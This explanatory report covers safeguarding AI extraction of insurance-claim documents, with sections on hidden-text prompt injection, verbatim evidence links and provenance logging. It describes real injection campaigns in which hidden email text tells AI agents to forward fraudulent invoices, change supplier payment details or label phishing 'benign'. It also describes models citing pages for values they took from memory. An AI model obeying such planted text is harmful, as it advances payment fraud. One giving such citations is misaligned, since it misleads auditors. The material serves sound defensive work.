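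The most effective attack was a number format that made Excel display a stored total of 1,000,000 as $1,000. It misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine of ten trials. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the line items, but the extractor had ignored the number format on those too, so they added up to the inflated total. An insurer's arithmetic check on an invoice would miss this error for the same reason.

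A better model would not solve the problem. Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of trials, while Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, was wrong in 24%. The coding agents that did best unpacked the file and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extraction.

Li's defence, Prism, tries to reconstruct what a person would see and gives only that text to the model. For most content it works from the file, without drawing anything:

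C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

Prism collects every piece of text in the file, removes the pieces that Office would hide, applies number formats and other display rules, then puts the pieces in order and joins them. The Office standard determines most of these steps, so code can do them without a model. Where the standard doesn't specify the layout, as with text boxes on a slide, Prism renders the document with two separate programs and has a model transcribe both images. If the transcripts disagree, Prism reports the passage as ambiguous.

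Three models given Prism's text answered correctly in every trial, including those on 28 further documents. Li generated those documents for the four attack mechanisms that the file-reading step handles, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Prism flagged five of 193 harmless files, and several of those five did contain text that a person would not see. The file-reading step takes about half a millisecond and the rendering step about 12 seconds.

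Prism's file-reading part doesn't yet cover slides, and in one test it failed to catch very small text. When Prism runs as a check on another extractor, it allows whole lines to appear in a different order to avoid constant false alarms, so it can miss the reversed contract clause.

### Emails and invoices

Attackers already combine hidden text with invoice fraud. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign that sent financial controllers invoices for about $88,000. Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that the emails posed as messages from the target company's founders or chief executives and included invented reply chains. They also contained an instruction, which mail programs don't display, for an AI agent to forward the email and its PDF to an address in the target's accounts department. Forwarding them would have moved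 a false invoice closer to payment.

Sublime Security tried emails containing hidden text on several models. Some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes prompt injection as a risk to manage, because no complete technical solution exists.

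Barracuda, another security company, described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) lists this among several real examples. It is the most worrying of them for claim 1042 because the schema has an account field.

Other emails target the spam filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text instructing a language model to classify the email as "benign". Data injection can serve the same purpose. IT Brew reported phishing emails padded with hidden passages about sportswear and a love story, apparently to make the whole message seem harmless. The researcher it interviewed had seen a few dozen unique cases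 in one week but had not seen any succeed. Sublime Security also found hidden text in a fake health-insurance announcement.

Invisible characters can also hide visible words from a program. In February 2026, a Microsoft rule for detecting hidden prompt injection began catching financial phishing emails instead. Microsoft (2026) found that the senders were putting invisible characters inside words such as "funding", so that people could read the words normally but filters failed to match them. An early version of the rule had also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain the same characters.

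### Comparing the two readings of claim 1042

These cases support keeping the original bytes and an image of each page, comparing the text read from the two before any model extracts a field, and storing the comparison. The following example applies this rule to the invoice in claim 1042.

1. The intake program saves the PDF unchanged.
2. A renderer with a fixed version and resolution turns each page into an image, and the insurer stores the images.
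3. The parser produces the extracted text, and an OCR program reads the images.
4. Ordinary code aligns the two texts page by page. It ignores spacing and small spelling differences in running text, but digits must match exactly.
5. The code lists text that occurs only in the extraction, text that occurs only in the image, and passages that differ.

On page 1, the date and the total match. On page 2, the parser returns a sentence that the OCR program doesn't find, and the invoice waits for a clerk. The stored result might look like this:

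```json
{
  "check": "c1", "original": "o2", "page": 2,
  "text": "t1", "image": "p2",
  "renderer": "renderer 3.1", "ocr": "ocr 2.0",
  "text_only": [{"start": 1180, "end": 1249}],
  "image_only": [], "different": [],
  "decision": "exclude from model input", "by": "clerk 17"
}
```

The result gives the hidden line's position instead of its words, to avoid creating another copy that a model might later read. The program leaves the extracted text unchanged and sends the model only a separate copy without the line, so the line never reaches the notes field.

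Ordinary code is a better choice here than a model, because the insurer can keep invisible text out of a field without knowing why it is invisible. A model would have to read the hidden text to judge it, which gives the attacker another chance to manipulate a model. The detectors in the CV study used a model to judge intent, which makes sense before accusing an applicant of cheating.

Many scanners save a picture of the page with an invisible layer of OCR text behind it, so that people can search the document. A rule against invisible text would flag all these harmless files, while a comparison of the texts passes any file whose layer matches the picture.

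The insurer could avoid the comparison by extracting everything from the images. That would remove the white line, but it would also replace the PDF's exact characters with OCR output, and one misread digit in a bank account number can misdirect a payment. At the CV study's price of 1.34 cents a document, comparing a million invoices would cost $13,400, and plain OCR would probably be cheaper. The insurer should also run the check on the email itself, since the campaigns of October 2026 hid their instructions there. Images of the psychiatric report need the same protection as the report.

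### False content on the visible page

If the clinic's invoice had the same sentence in black type, the comparison would pass because both readings would contain it. It would also pass a false total or a criminal's bank account if both readings showed it. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails that asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000 each, with a fabricated invoice and a forwarded thread that were both visible. Ahmed (2026) reported a similar deception aimed at an AI summariser in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*.

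The comparison also can't catch errors in scans without a text layer, because the only extracted text comes from the image itself. If an attacker makes an OCR program or a vision-language model misread the image, for example with faint marks that a person overlooks, there is no second text to compare. A second OCR program would help somewhat, although two programs can make the same mistake.

Catching a false bank account number on a legible invoice requires information from outside the document, such as the account number the insurer used for its last payment to the clinic.

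## Linking each field to the passage that supports it

Once the extracted text agrees with the visible page, the insurer can store a pointer from each field in claim 1042 to the words that support it. This pointer, called the evidence link, is attached to the verbatim value because the normalised value may not appear in the document. A clerk who follows the link for the treatment date sees "03/04/2026" on the invoice and 4 March in the database, and has a good chance of noticing that the day and month were swapped.

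An evidence link can take four forms. For the invoice total, they might be:

| Form | Link for the total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page number | Page 1 | The clerk still has to find the amount |
| Quoted passage | "Total 1.234,50 EUR" | The same words may occur twice |
| Character range | Characters 842 to 854 of text t1 | It fits only one version of the extracted text |
| Bounding box | A rectangle on the image of page 1 | The parser or OCR program has to supply positions |

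The character range is the most useful form for a program, because the others follow from it. Code can cut the quote out of the text, look up the page and merge the boxes that the parser or OCR program recorded for each word. (With a vision-language model that reads the page image directly, the insurer would have to run OCR as well to get a text to search.)

### Quotes or positions

There are two ways to get the range. The model can quote the passage, and ordinary code then searches the extracted text for the quote. Or the model can return the start and end positions, and code copies the text between them. Returning positions avoids retyping errors, but models are bad at it because they receive text as tokens, which are often several characters long, rather than as individual characters.

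Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared these methods on four open-weight models. In one task, the models marked the names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages. In another, they searched random words for a phrase that could occur several times, where only some occurrences counted. The score is an F1 computed over characters, so a partly correct passage earns partial credit. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored as follows:

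| What the model returns | Names | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, with tags around the passages | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Character positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| A quote | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| A quote and which occurrence it is | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Tagging works well but makes the model write out the entire document again. Quoting requires far less output and did almost as well on names. It did badly on repeated phrases because a search for the quoted text finds more than one match. Asking the model for the occurrence number as well solved most of that problem.

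Models also tend to tidy up text as they copy it. One input contained "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama returned "Saint-Gaudens", which a plain search doesn't find. Semin and colleagues' remedy, LogitMatch, makes the model start each quote with a token that occurs in the input and continue with tokens from the same passage. This guarantees that the quote exists in the input, but not that it is the right one. LogitMatch requires control over how the model picks tokens, so it suits models that an organisation runs itself. The gain was uneven, and Llama did slightly worse on names with LogitMatch than with ordinary quoting.

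These models are modest by late-2026 standards, and the main tests ran without reasoning. Current models would very likely copy text more accurately, but the insurer would still need to search the document to know whether a particular quote is real.

Contract fields are harder to link than invoice fields because the stored value often differs from the document's wording. In *Systems for Grounding AI Extraction in the Source Document*, Kutiyanawala, Zhou and colleagues describe how the contract-software company Ironclad links a value such as "Net 30" to the wording "payment within thirty (30) days of receipt of invoice". The extracting model returns the value, the original wording and a description of where it found them. A second model then receives the OCR tokens with their positions and picks out the matching ones. In the company's example, "Chief Executive Officer" occurs twice on a page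 of 847 tokens, and the second model uses the description to pick tokens 812 to 814, in the signature block.

If the second model finds nothing, Ironclad's system falls back on text similarity, "always attempting to ground rather than returning nothing". That is a poor rule for an audit unless the record marks such links as guesses. Ironclad reports that with the move to language models, the share of its predictions of the other party to a contract that users accepted unedited rose by 12 to 15 percentage points. That comparison covers the whole move, so it doesn't measure how much the links contributed.

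### Matching the total in claim 1042

For an invoice, quoting and searching is the simpler choice. Code can look for the model's quote in four steps and stop at the first that succeeds:

1. **Exact match.** Search the extracted text for the quote, character by character.
2. **Normalised match.** In both the quote and a copy of the text, turn line breaks and unusual spaces into ordinary spaces and rejoin words hyphenated across lines. Search again, then translate the position back to the unchanged text.
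3. **Fuzzy match.** Find the most similar passage and accept it if the similarity reaches a threshold.
4. **Reject.** Store no link and send the field back to the model or to a clerk.

A simple measure of similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other and n is the length of the longer string. With a threshold of 90%, the total might go through the steps like this:

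| The model's quote | First three steps | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234,50 EUR | Exact match | Accept |
| The same, but the PDF has an unusual space before EUR | Normalised match | Accept |
| 1234.50 EUR | Two changes in 12 characters, 83.3%, no match | Reject and ask for the original wording |
| 1.234,60 EUR | One change in 12 characters, 91.7%, fuzzy match | Reject |

The fuzzy step rejects the correct amount in the wrong format and accepts the wrong amount, so amounts, dates and account numbers should never go through it. When it is used on running text, the digits should still have to match exactly. The second step should not remove punctuation either, because 1.234,50 and 123.450 would both become 123450.

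A match also has to be unique. If the clinic billed a single treatment, "1.234,50 EUR" may appear both as a line item and as the total. The model should then quote the label as well, as in "Total 1.234,50 EUR", or give the occurrence number. When the search succeeds, code copies the verbatim value from the extracted text, so the database holds the document's characters and not the model's copy of them:

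```json
{
  "link": "e1", "value": "v3", "original": "o2", "text": "t1",
  "page": 1, "start": 842, "end": 854,
  "box": [0.71, 0.62, 0.84, 0.64],
  "match": "exact", "basis": "explicit"
}
```

Hidden text gives an exact match too, which is why the comparison with the visible page has to come first.

### LangExtract

Google's open-source Python library LangExtract works by quoting and searching. In *Introducing LangExtract*, Google promises exact character offsets for every extracted item. The project's PyPI description, *LangExtract*, says the library is not an officially supported Google product.

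The user writes instructions and at least one worked example in which the extracted text is copied exactly from the example document. The model returns each item with a class, the text and any attributes, and the library searches the source for that text. If it can't find the text, it sets the item's character interval to "None". This can happen when the model copies an item from the worked example instead of the document. The insurer might then pay claim 1042 into the account on the example invoice. The library keeps unmatched items in the results, so the user has to add a line of code to filter them out.

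LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to an independent version in the programming language Elixir, sets out the matching rules that this version takes over from the original. The program first goes through all the items in order, so that the second "Ahab" from a chapter of *Moby-Dick* gets linked to the second "Ahab" in the text. Each link then has one of four statuses:

- **exact:** the words occur in a row, ignoring capital letters
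- **lesser:** only the opening words of the quote occur
- **fuzzy:** by default, at least 75% of the quote's words occur in the same order, and they make up at least a third of the passage
- **not found:** none of these applies

These defaults suit names in a novel better than amounts on an invoice. Suppose the invoice has "Total due 1.234,50 EUR" and the model returns "Total due 1.234,60 EUR". The opening words match, so the program creates a "lesser" link. With that option turned off, it still creates a fuzzy link, because three of the four words match and a fuzzy link requires 75%. An insurer using this version should accept only exact links for numbers, and the guide recommends checking the linked text again wherever the wording must be verbatim.

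The guide also warns that the Elixir version counts positions in bytes. The é in its example, "café au lait", takes up two bytes, so code that treats the byte positions of "au lait" as character positions gets "u lait" without any error message. A € sign takes three bytes in the same encoding, so one before the total would shift the range by two characters. The insurer should store the unit with the positions or use the same unit everywhere.

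Attributes in LangExtract have no link of their own to the source text. LangExtract's description demonstrates the tool on a sentence about Juliet and suggests that a user could ask for an attribute such as "Capulet family daughter". The sentence doesn't mention the Capulets, so that information would come from the model's general knowledge. The link for Juliet's name would still lead to a real passage, but that passage would support only the name.

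### ExtractBench

LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, from July 2026, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents with 4,869 pages. It scored both the values and the links. The value scores below are F1 on documents of up to 10 pages and of more than 50, and the link scores cover all lengths:

| System | Values, short | Values, long | Right page | Right words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 46.4% |
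| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 92.0% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Extend Max Context | 92.0% | 51.3% | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Datalab | 62.8% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 27.9% | 0% | 0% |

On long documents, the weaker systems mostly left out whole records instead of misreading them. Evidence links can't reveal these omissions, because a missing record has no link for a clerk to follow. Only 20 of the documents were this long, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

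A link earns credit only if the value is correct. For the page-level score, the system must also name the right page. For the word-level score, its box must overlap a verified box on that page closely enough:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

IoU ("intersection over union") is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. On the invoice, the correct box encloses the 12 characters of "1.234,50 EUR". If all characters are equally wide, a box around "Total 1.234,50 EUR" scores 12/18, or 0.67, and passes. A box around "Total amount due 1.234,50 EUR" scores 12/29, or 0.41, and fails, although it would still show a clerk where the amount is.

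Some of the links behind the best system's drop from 84.9% to 46.4% would therefore be good enough for a person, but the scores don't show how many. The gap still matters on a dense page with twenty similar amounts, where a clerk who has only the page number must do most of the searching, but it matters much less on a two-page invoice.

The benchmark's makers sell LlamaExtract, the system that came first on all three overall scores. Most of their method is public and the scoring is automatic, so others can check the results. For the scanned forms, though, a single extraction pipeline proposed each box before human annotators reviewed it. Annotators probably leave reasonable boxes unchanged, which could favour that pipeline, and any system that draws boxes the same way, in the word-level scores.

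Eight systems, all vision-language models or coding agents, scored zero on links because they return no boxes by default. The two commercial models were prompted for values but not for sources. The zeros therefore don't show how well these systems would do if asked for evidence. An insurer could have any of these systems return quotes and then run the four matching steps on them.

### Citations that a model adds afterwards

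A model can cite a relevant page for a value it did not get from that page. Suppose the insurer adds a field for the clinic's country. The model recognises a well-known hospital from its training data, fills in "Germany" and cites page 1, where the hospital's name appears. The value is right and the citation is relevant, but nothing on the page establishes the country. The model may assign another hospital to the wrong country and cite an equally convincing page.

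In *Stage–Audit*, Shen (2026) studied this problem in tables that a model assembles from Wikipedia. A user might ask which films won Best Picture in the 2020s, who directed them and how much they earned. The award's page lists the winners, but the system has to find the directors and earnings on each film's page. A model that has memorized the answers can write the table first and add the citations later.

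In Shen's method, every row must have a web address and a pointer to the section, table or information box that supports it before it enters the table. A model may use its memory to decide where to look, but not to justify a row. A second model, the auditor, can't edit the table and can only add findings from a list of 12 checks. Some of these checks cover problems that can't be seen in any single row, such as a missing winner.

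Megagon Labs' *Stage-Audit*, an account from Shen's employer, gives results for 45 queries for which the correct additional pages were known:

| Method | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A model without the rules | 0.356 | 0.334 |
| A model with the source rule and the auditor | 0.505 | 0.451 |

Following every link on the starting page gave a precision of 0.020, with an average of 612 pages per query. The gain from the rules was smaller with Llama 3.3.

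The test measures whether a system finds the right pages, not how often a model adds citations from memory, so it is better evidence for the rules than for the problem they are meant to fix. Even with the rules, about half of the pages the system chose were wrong. A model could also satisfy the source rule by remembering a fact and then finding a passage that contains it. This does no harm for most records, because the passage still supports the value. The insurer can check whether a model is relying on memory by changing the account number in a copy of an invoice and seeing whether the output changes too.

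A working source pointer is weak evidence that the source supports the field. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), all 200 sampled pointers led to a document, but when two models separately compared 20 records with their sources in detail, one model found unsupported content in three places.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of datasets, uses a stricter procedure. One AI agent fills in the fields. It may not use prior knowledge, and it must quote the decisive sentence and give its location. A second agent reads the sources before it sees the first agent's draft, which makes it less likely to accept a quote just because it sounds right. It then marks each decisive claim as confirmed, misquoted, not found, contradicted or left out of the draft, and people settle the disagreements. To apply the ban on prior knowledge to claim 1042, code must find the verbatim value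 in the passage quoted from the invoice, so "Germany" would fail unless the passage contained that word.

### Computed values

Some values are not stated in any passage. If the invoice requires payment within 30 days of receipt and the email arrived on 8 April, the due date is 8 May, which appears in neither document. A model asked for the due date would have to calculate it and might quote only the 30-day term.

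It is better to have the model extract the term, take the date of receipt from the email and let code add the two to get the due date. The due date then has an evidence link to each original document, and a rule instead of a quote. A clerk who doubts the date can see whether the term, the receipt date or the addition is wrong.

### Inferred categories

The value in a category field, such as "emergency treatment", is often a judgement about a passage rather than text copied from it. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Mortezaagha, Shaw and colleagues (2026) extracted many such fields from 734 medical articles on measuring blood levels of certain anticoagulants. Their schema pairs each complex category, such as study design, with a field for the exact sentence that justifies it. If the article is ambiguous, the model must return null.

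The system processes up to eight pages at a time and then merges the results. If two parts of an article give different study designs, it flags the record for a person to review instead of choosing between them. It keeps every distinct quote, so a reviewer can see all the places where the article discusses the matter.

Mortezaagha and colleagues report that nearly all supported decisions came with a quoted sentence. But their method doesn't use code to check that the sentence appears in the article, so this figure counts filled-in fields rather than verified quotes. Running the matching steps on the stored sentences would be an easy improvement.

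A quote can be genuine and still not support the category it is cited for. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) used models to catalogue which countries are represented in language datasets, with a page and a quote as evidence. Human reviewers checked 400 of the first records and judged the country wrong in 187. A common mistake was to assign a country because a dataset's creators worked there or because its language is spoken there. An accurate quote about the creators' university, for example, doesn't show whose language the dataset contains.

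The researchers tightened the rules and reran the extraction with a newer model. They labelled each country as explicit, inferred or unattributed, and 177 of the 187 wrong attributions were no longer in the explicit group. The stricter rules left few usable records. Only 18.2% of the 13,462 records in the final collection have an explicit country, or 26.0% if inferred countries are included. An insurer can make the same distinction in the "basis" entry of each link and require a person's approval before an inferred category affects a payment.

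### Absent fields

If the program finds no bank account number on an invoice, it has no passage to cite as proof that the number is missing. The link can at most record which pages and which version of the text the program searched, and point to the empty space if the form has one. A clerk can then check the page image to see whether the number is missing or the parser skipped a footer.

*ExtractBench* follows a similar rule for checkboxes. An unmarked checkbox counts as "false" and needs no quote, but if its page is missing from the filing, the answer is null. On the scanned forms, about 84% of the human-verified entries have a bounding box around the value, and most of the others are blank fields. An insurer that required a quote for every field would therefore reject many correct answers or push the model to invent evidence.

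### A correct quote in the wrong field

Suppose the invoice also gives its own date, 07/04/2026, and the model enters it as the treatment date. The search finds the quote exactly once, on the right page, and the box fits tightly, so every matching step succeeds even though the value belongs in another field. *ExtractBench* lists this as a typical risk on dense forms, which repeat dates, identifiers and amounts in the same format.

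Code can catch some of these errors if the quote includes the label. It compares "Invoice date" with a list of accepted labels for the treatment date, finds no match and holds the field for review. It can also flag two fields that link to the same characters, as would happen here if the schema also had an invoice date. In a table, the label may be at the top of a column, far from the value in the extracted text, so code has to use the boxes to look for it above the value or to its left. A new clinic may use a label that isn't on the list, and then a clerk has to check the page.

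## Logging how each value was produced

An evidence link takes the clerk from the treatment date in claim 1042 to "03/04/2026" on the invoice. It doesn't show which program turned those characters into 4 March, or which other claims that program handled. For that, the insurer needs a provenance log, an append-only list of events that records which inputs, software, model and people produced each value.

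### Drawing the claim in PROV

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general standard for describing how something was produced, in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a stored date. An activity, such as parsing, takes place over time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

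The relations between them have names in the past tense, because they describe what happened and not what should happen:

| Relation | Meaning | In claim 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Parsing used the PDF |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | Parsing produced the extracted text |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity influenced the content of another | The stored date came from the model's output |
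| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | Clerk 17 excluded the hidden line |

The listing below shows the history of the wrong date in W3C's notation, where o2 is the invoice, t1 is its extracted text, t2 is the copy without the white line, m1 is the raw model output, and v1 is the first stored date.

```
used(parse1, o2)        wasGeneratedBy(t1, parse1)
used(exclude1, t1)      wasGeneratedBy(t2, exclude1)
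used(extract1, t2)      wasGeneratedBy(m1, extract1)
used(normalise1, m1)    wasGeneratedBy(v1, normalise1)

wasDerivedFrom(v1, m1)

wasAssociatedWith(exclude1, clerk17)
wasAssociatedWith(extract1, modelA, prompt12)
wasAssociatedWith(normalise1, normaliser, monthfirst1)
```

The third name in each of the last two lines is a plan, PROV's term for a procedure that an agent followed, such as a prompt or a conversion rule. The clerk starts at v1, goes back one step to normalise1 and finds the month-first rule. A search for every other activity with the same plan returns the other claims that may have wrong dates.

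W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The chart's provenance shows that an employee of a chart company grouped a government dataset by region, using a separate list of regions, and then drew the chart. The error could be in the dataset, the list, the grouping or the drawing, and the blogger knows whom to ask about each.

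PROV's "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" are easy to confuse. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it. The painting activity used that paint, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, which is difficult with a language model because the model reads the whole invoice and nobody can observe which words produced the date. A program can log "used" automatically by recording what it sends to the model. For "wasDerivedFrom", the best available evidence is a link to a matching passage, but the link doesn't prove that the value came from that passage.

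### One complete event

PROV provides a standard way to describe how a value was produced, but the insurer still has to decide what to record for each extraction. Some of the entries below are digests. A digest is a short, fixed-length code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Digests of the original and of the text sent | Confirm which files the model received |
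| Parser and version | Find other documents with the same parsing fault |
| Exact model identifier | Find everything that a faulty model produced |
| Prompt and schema versions | See what the insurer asked for |
| Settings | Check whether a changed setting explains a changed result |
| Raw output | See the answer before any code altered it |
| Start and end time | Put events in order and compare them with a supplier's outages |
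| Service and responsible person or team | Know whom to ask |

For claim 1042, the event could look like this, with the digests shortened to fit:

```json
{
  "event": "x3", "type": "extraction", "status": "completed",
  "started": "2026-04-08T09:14:02Z",
  "ended": "2026-04-08T09:14:06Z",
  "inputs": [
    {"id": "o2", "role": "original", "digest": "sha256:4be1..."},
    {"id": "t2", "role": "text sent", "digest": "sha256:a07c..."}
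  ],
  "parser": "parser 4.2",
  "model": {"requested": "model-a-2026-02-11",
            "reported": "model-a-2026-02-11"},
  "prompt": {"id": "claims-prompt 12", "digest": "sha256:71d9..."},
  "schema": {"id": "claims 7", "digest": "sha256:e530..."},
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_output_tokens": 2000},
  "request_digest": "sha256:0c8f...",
  "output": {"id": "m1", "digest": "sha256:b624..."},
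  "attempt": 1,
  "service": "extractor 3.8",
  "responsible": "claims intake team",
  "reviewed_by": null
}
```

The event records both the model the insurer requested and the one the supplier reported, because they can differ. The request digest covers the full message sent to the model, including the invoice text that the program inserts into the prompt. The output stays in its own layer, and the event only points to it. The program should save the output and the event in a single database transaction, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. A failed call also gets an event, with an error code.

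This event doesn't explain the wrong date, which was introduced later, in the normalising step. Parsing, excluding the hidden line, normalising and correcting therefore each need their own event too. If a single event covered "processing claim 1042", it would list both the model and the month-first rule, and the clerk couldn't tell which had caused the wrong date.

### Why the recipe doesn't replace the output

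Storing the raw output is useful even when the input, model, prompt and settings are on record. For several reasons, the insurer can't rely on running the extraction again instead.

Suppliers withdraw old models, and after that nobody outside the supplier can rerun an extraction that used them. Many also offer a short model name that they redirect to newer versions from time to time. An insurer that logged only the short name would not know which version it had used.

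Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each next token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. But computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine kept three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010. A model server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ.

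In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. They set the temperature to zero but got 80 different answers. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but a database comparison would treat them as different values. When the researchers replaced the calculation routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

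A long answer gives a model far more chances to vary between calls than a date copied from an invoice does. Repeated calls would probably agree nearly every time on a clearly printed total. They are more likely to disagree where the document is ambiguous, and those are the values that people dispute. An insurer that runs its own model can use the slower, repeatable routines, but the supplier makes that choice for a hosted model.

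Individual values can change between configurations even when the benchmark score is stable. In the test on Spanish electricity bills, Gemini's F1 hardly changed across 19 configurations. But F1 is an average over many values, so two runs on the same documents could each get 96% of the values right and still disagree on as many as 8%, if they make mistakes on different values.

A rerun in September shows only what the model returns at that time. If it returns the correct date, the clerk still doesn't know whether the April mistake came from the model or from a program that later processed its output. To find out, the clerk needs the stored output from April. The recipe is still useful for finding related records and for testing whether changing the prompt would fix a fault.

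### HL7's guide for health data

The most developed standard for this kind of record is HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*. FHIR is HL7's format for exchanging health information in small units called resources, such as one laboratory result or one diagnostic report. The standard specifies how to mark resources that AI has produced or changed, and how to record what the AI did.

The label is a code, AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes into a security element that every resource has in the same place, so a program can find it without a second query. Any resource that AI has influenced must carry the label, even if AI influenced only one element. Further labels can mark individual elements, such as the conclusion of a report whose measurements came from a laboratory. The label doesn't show which model was involved, how much it contributed or whether a doctor checked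 the result.

Those details go into a separate resource that follows the guide's AI Provenance profile. (A profile is a set of extra rules for an existing type of resource.) FHIR's Provenance resource was designed with PROV in mind, as HL7 notes, and the parts correspond closely:

| Claim 1042 | PROV | AI Provenance profile |
|---|---|---|
| The new record | Entity generated | Target |
| The model | Agent | Agent, described as a device of type "Artificial-Intelligence" |
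| A clerk who checks the output | Agent | Another agent |
| The invoice and the prompt | Entities used | Entities |
| When the extraction took place | Activity's start and end | Occurred |
| When the program wrote the log entry | Time at which the provenance itself arose | Recorded |

The profile can also point to a model card, which is the developer's description of the model and its training data. The version that HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026 required a target, a recording time and an AI agent, but made the inputs and the time of the activity optional. A Provenance resource could therefore satisfy that profile without naming the document or the prompt. An insurer that wants to trace a wrong date would have to require those entries in its own rules.

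One of the guide's examples closely matches the task in claim 1042. A provider receives laboratory results as a PDF, and an AI turns them into a patient record and one or more test results, all of which get the label. HL7 explains that if somebody later finds a fault, they can search for the model's device entry to find every resource with a Provenance record that names it, or search for the PDF to find everything extracted from it. These searches identify records to review, which aren't necessarily wrong.

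This works for a faulty prompt only if the prompt is a separate document that many Provenance records refer to. If each record contains its own copy, the records share no identifier to search for, which is a good reason to give "claims-prompt 12" its own identifier.

The guide's weak point is that it leaves Provenance optional. A hospital can comply fully by attaching labels and still be unable to tell a faulty model's output from another model's. An empty search result doesn't show that AI wasn't involved. The labels also depend on senders declaring AI use honestly and correctly, since the guide provides no way to detect undeclared AI involvement.

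HL7 distinguishes provenance from an audit trail. In its example of an AI that prepares for a patient's appointment, the audit trail can show that the AI searched the whole medical history, while provenance lists only what the AI judged relevant and used. That division is risky for documents from outside. If a hidden sentence had changed the result for claim 1042, a list of what the model considered relevant might well omit that sentence, so the extraction event should list everything the program sent to the model. The same example leaves the AI's temporary analysis out of the patient's record. That keeps the record short, but if no other system stores the analysis, nobody can later check how it affected the doctor's report.

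Few organisations seem to have used the guide so far. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the notes of a developers' meeting on 6 August, describes a product used in two German practices with about ten doctors. Speech recognition produces a text, a program replaces identifying details, a language model suggests FHIR resources, and a doctor approves them. Malte Sussdorff, who built the product, said that the design took about an hour with an AI agent and the implementation took a day. He is adding an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field, and clicking the marker opens the full Provenance.

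The guide has no rules for such chains of AI steps. At the meeting, Gino Canessa of Microsoft argued that transcription, extraction and form-filling each need their own Provenance. Sussdorff's team already does this for speech recognition, saving the text as a separate resource with its own record. Sam Schifman of Red Hat added that links to source passages belong in the Provenance and not in the medical resource, where they would add a lot of bulk that may not be useful to the people and programs reading it.

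HL7 has not finished the guide. In August, the group was still working through comments from the ballot, and the biggest open question was whether to make the label compulsory. HL7 has since made it compulsory and added a way to record how certain an AI inference is. The current build is version 1.0.0, with the status STU 1 (a first standard for trial use), but HL7 also marks it "not an authorized publication". The guide is not among the publications listed in HL7's news feed, *Universal Realm*, from 28 July to 28 October 2026. A software company can start building on the draft, but it should expect some rules to change.

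### Recording approvals

The event for the normalising step shows that the month-first rule produced the wrong date, but not who put that rule into production for a country where dates start with the day, or whether anyone tested it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a design that keeps such decisions in the same log as the technical events. The design's first layer, capture, uses small add-ons to existing software to report events such as a completed deployment or a changed setting. The second, storage, keeps these events in an append-only file protected against later alteration. The third gives auditors tools to verify this protection, and to filter and export events.

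People add three further types of event. An approval authorises something, such as a new model version. A risk waiver permits an exception within stated limits. An attestation formally states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each records the person responsible, the reason and the scope. An organisation can then set rules that connect these events and the others. For example, a rule might block any deployment that isn't covered by an approval.

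Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such logs with an invented hospital assistant that drafts visit notes. Months after its introduction, the safety office notices that patients are getting follow-up care late. The hospital has to find out which version and prompt were active, who approved the wider rollout and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. How often reviewers make changes matters for claim 1042 too. If clerks approve 500 records an hour without a single correction, "reviewed by clerk 17" is weak evidence that the clerk checked the record.

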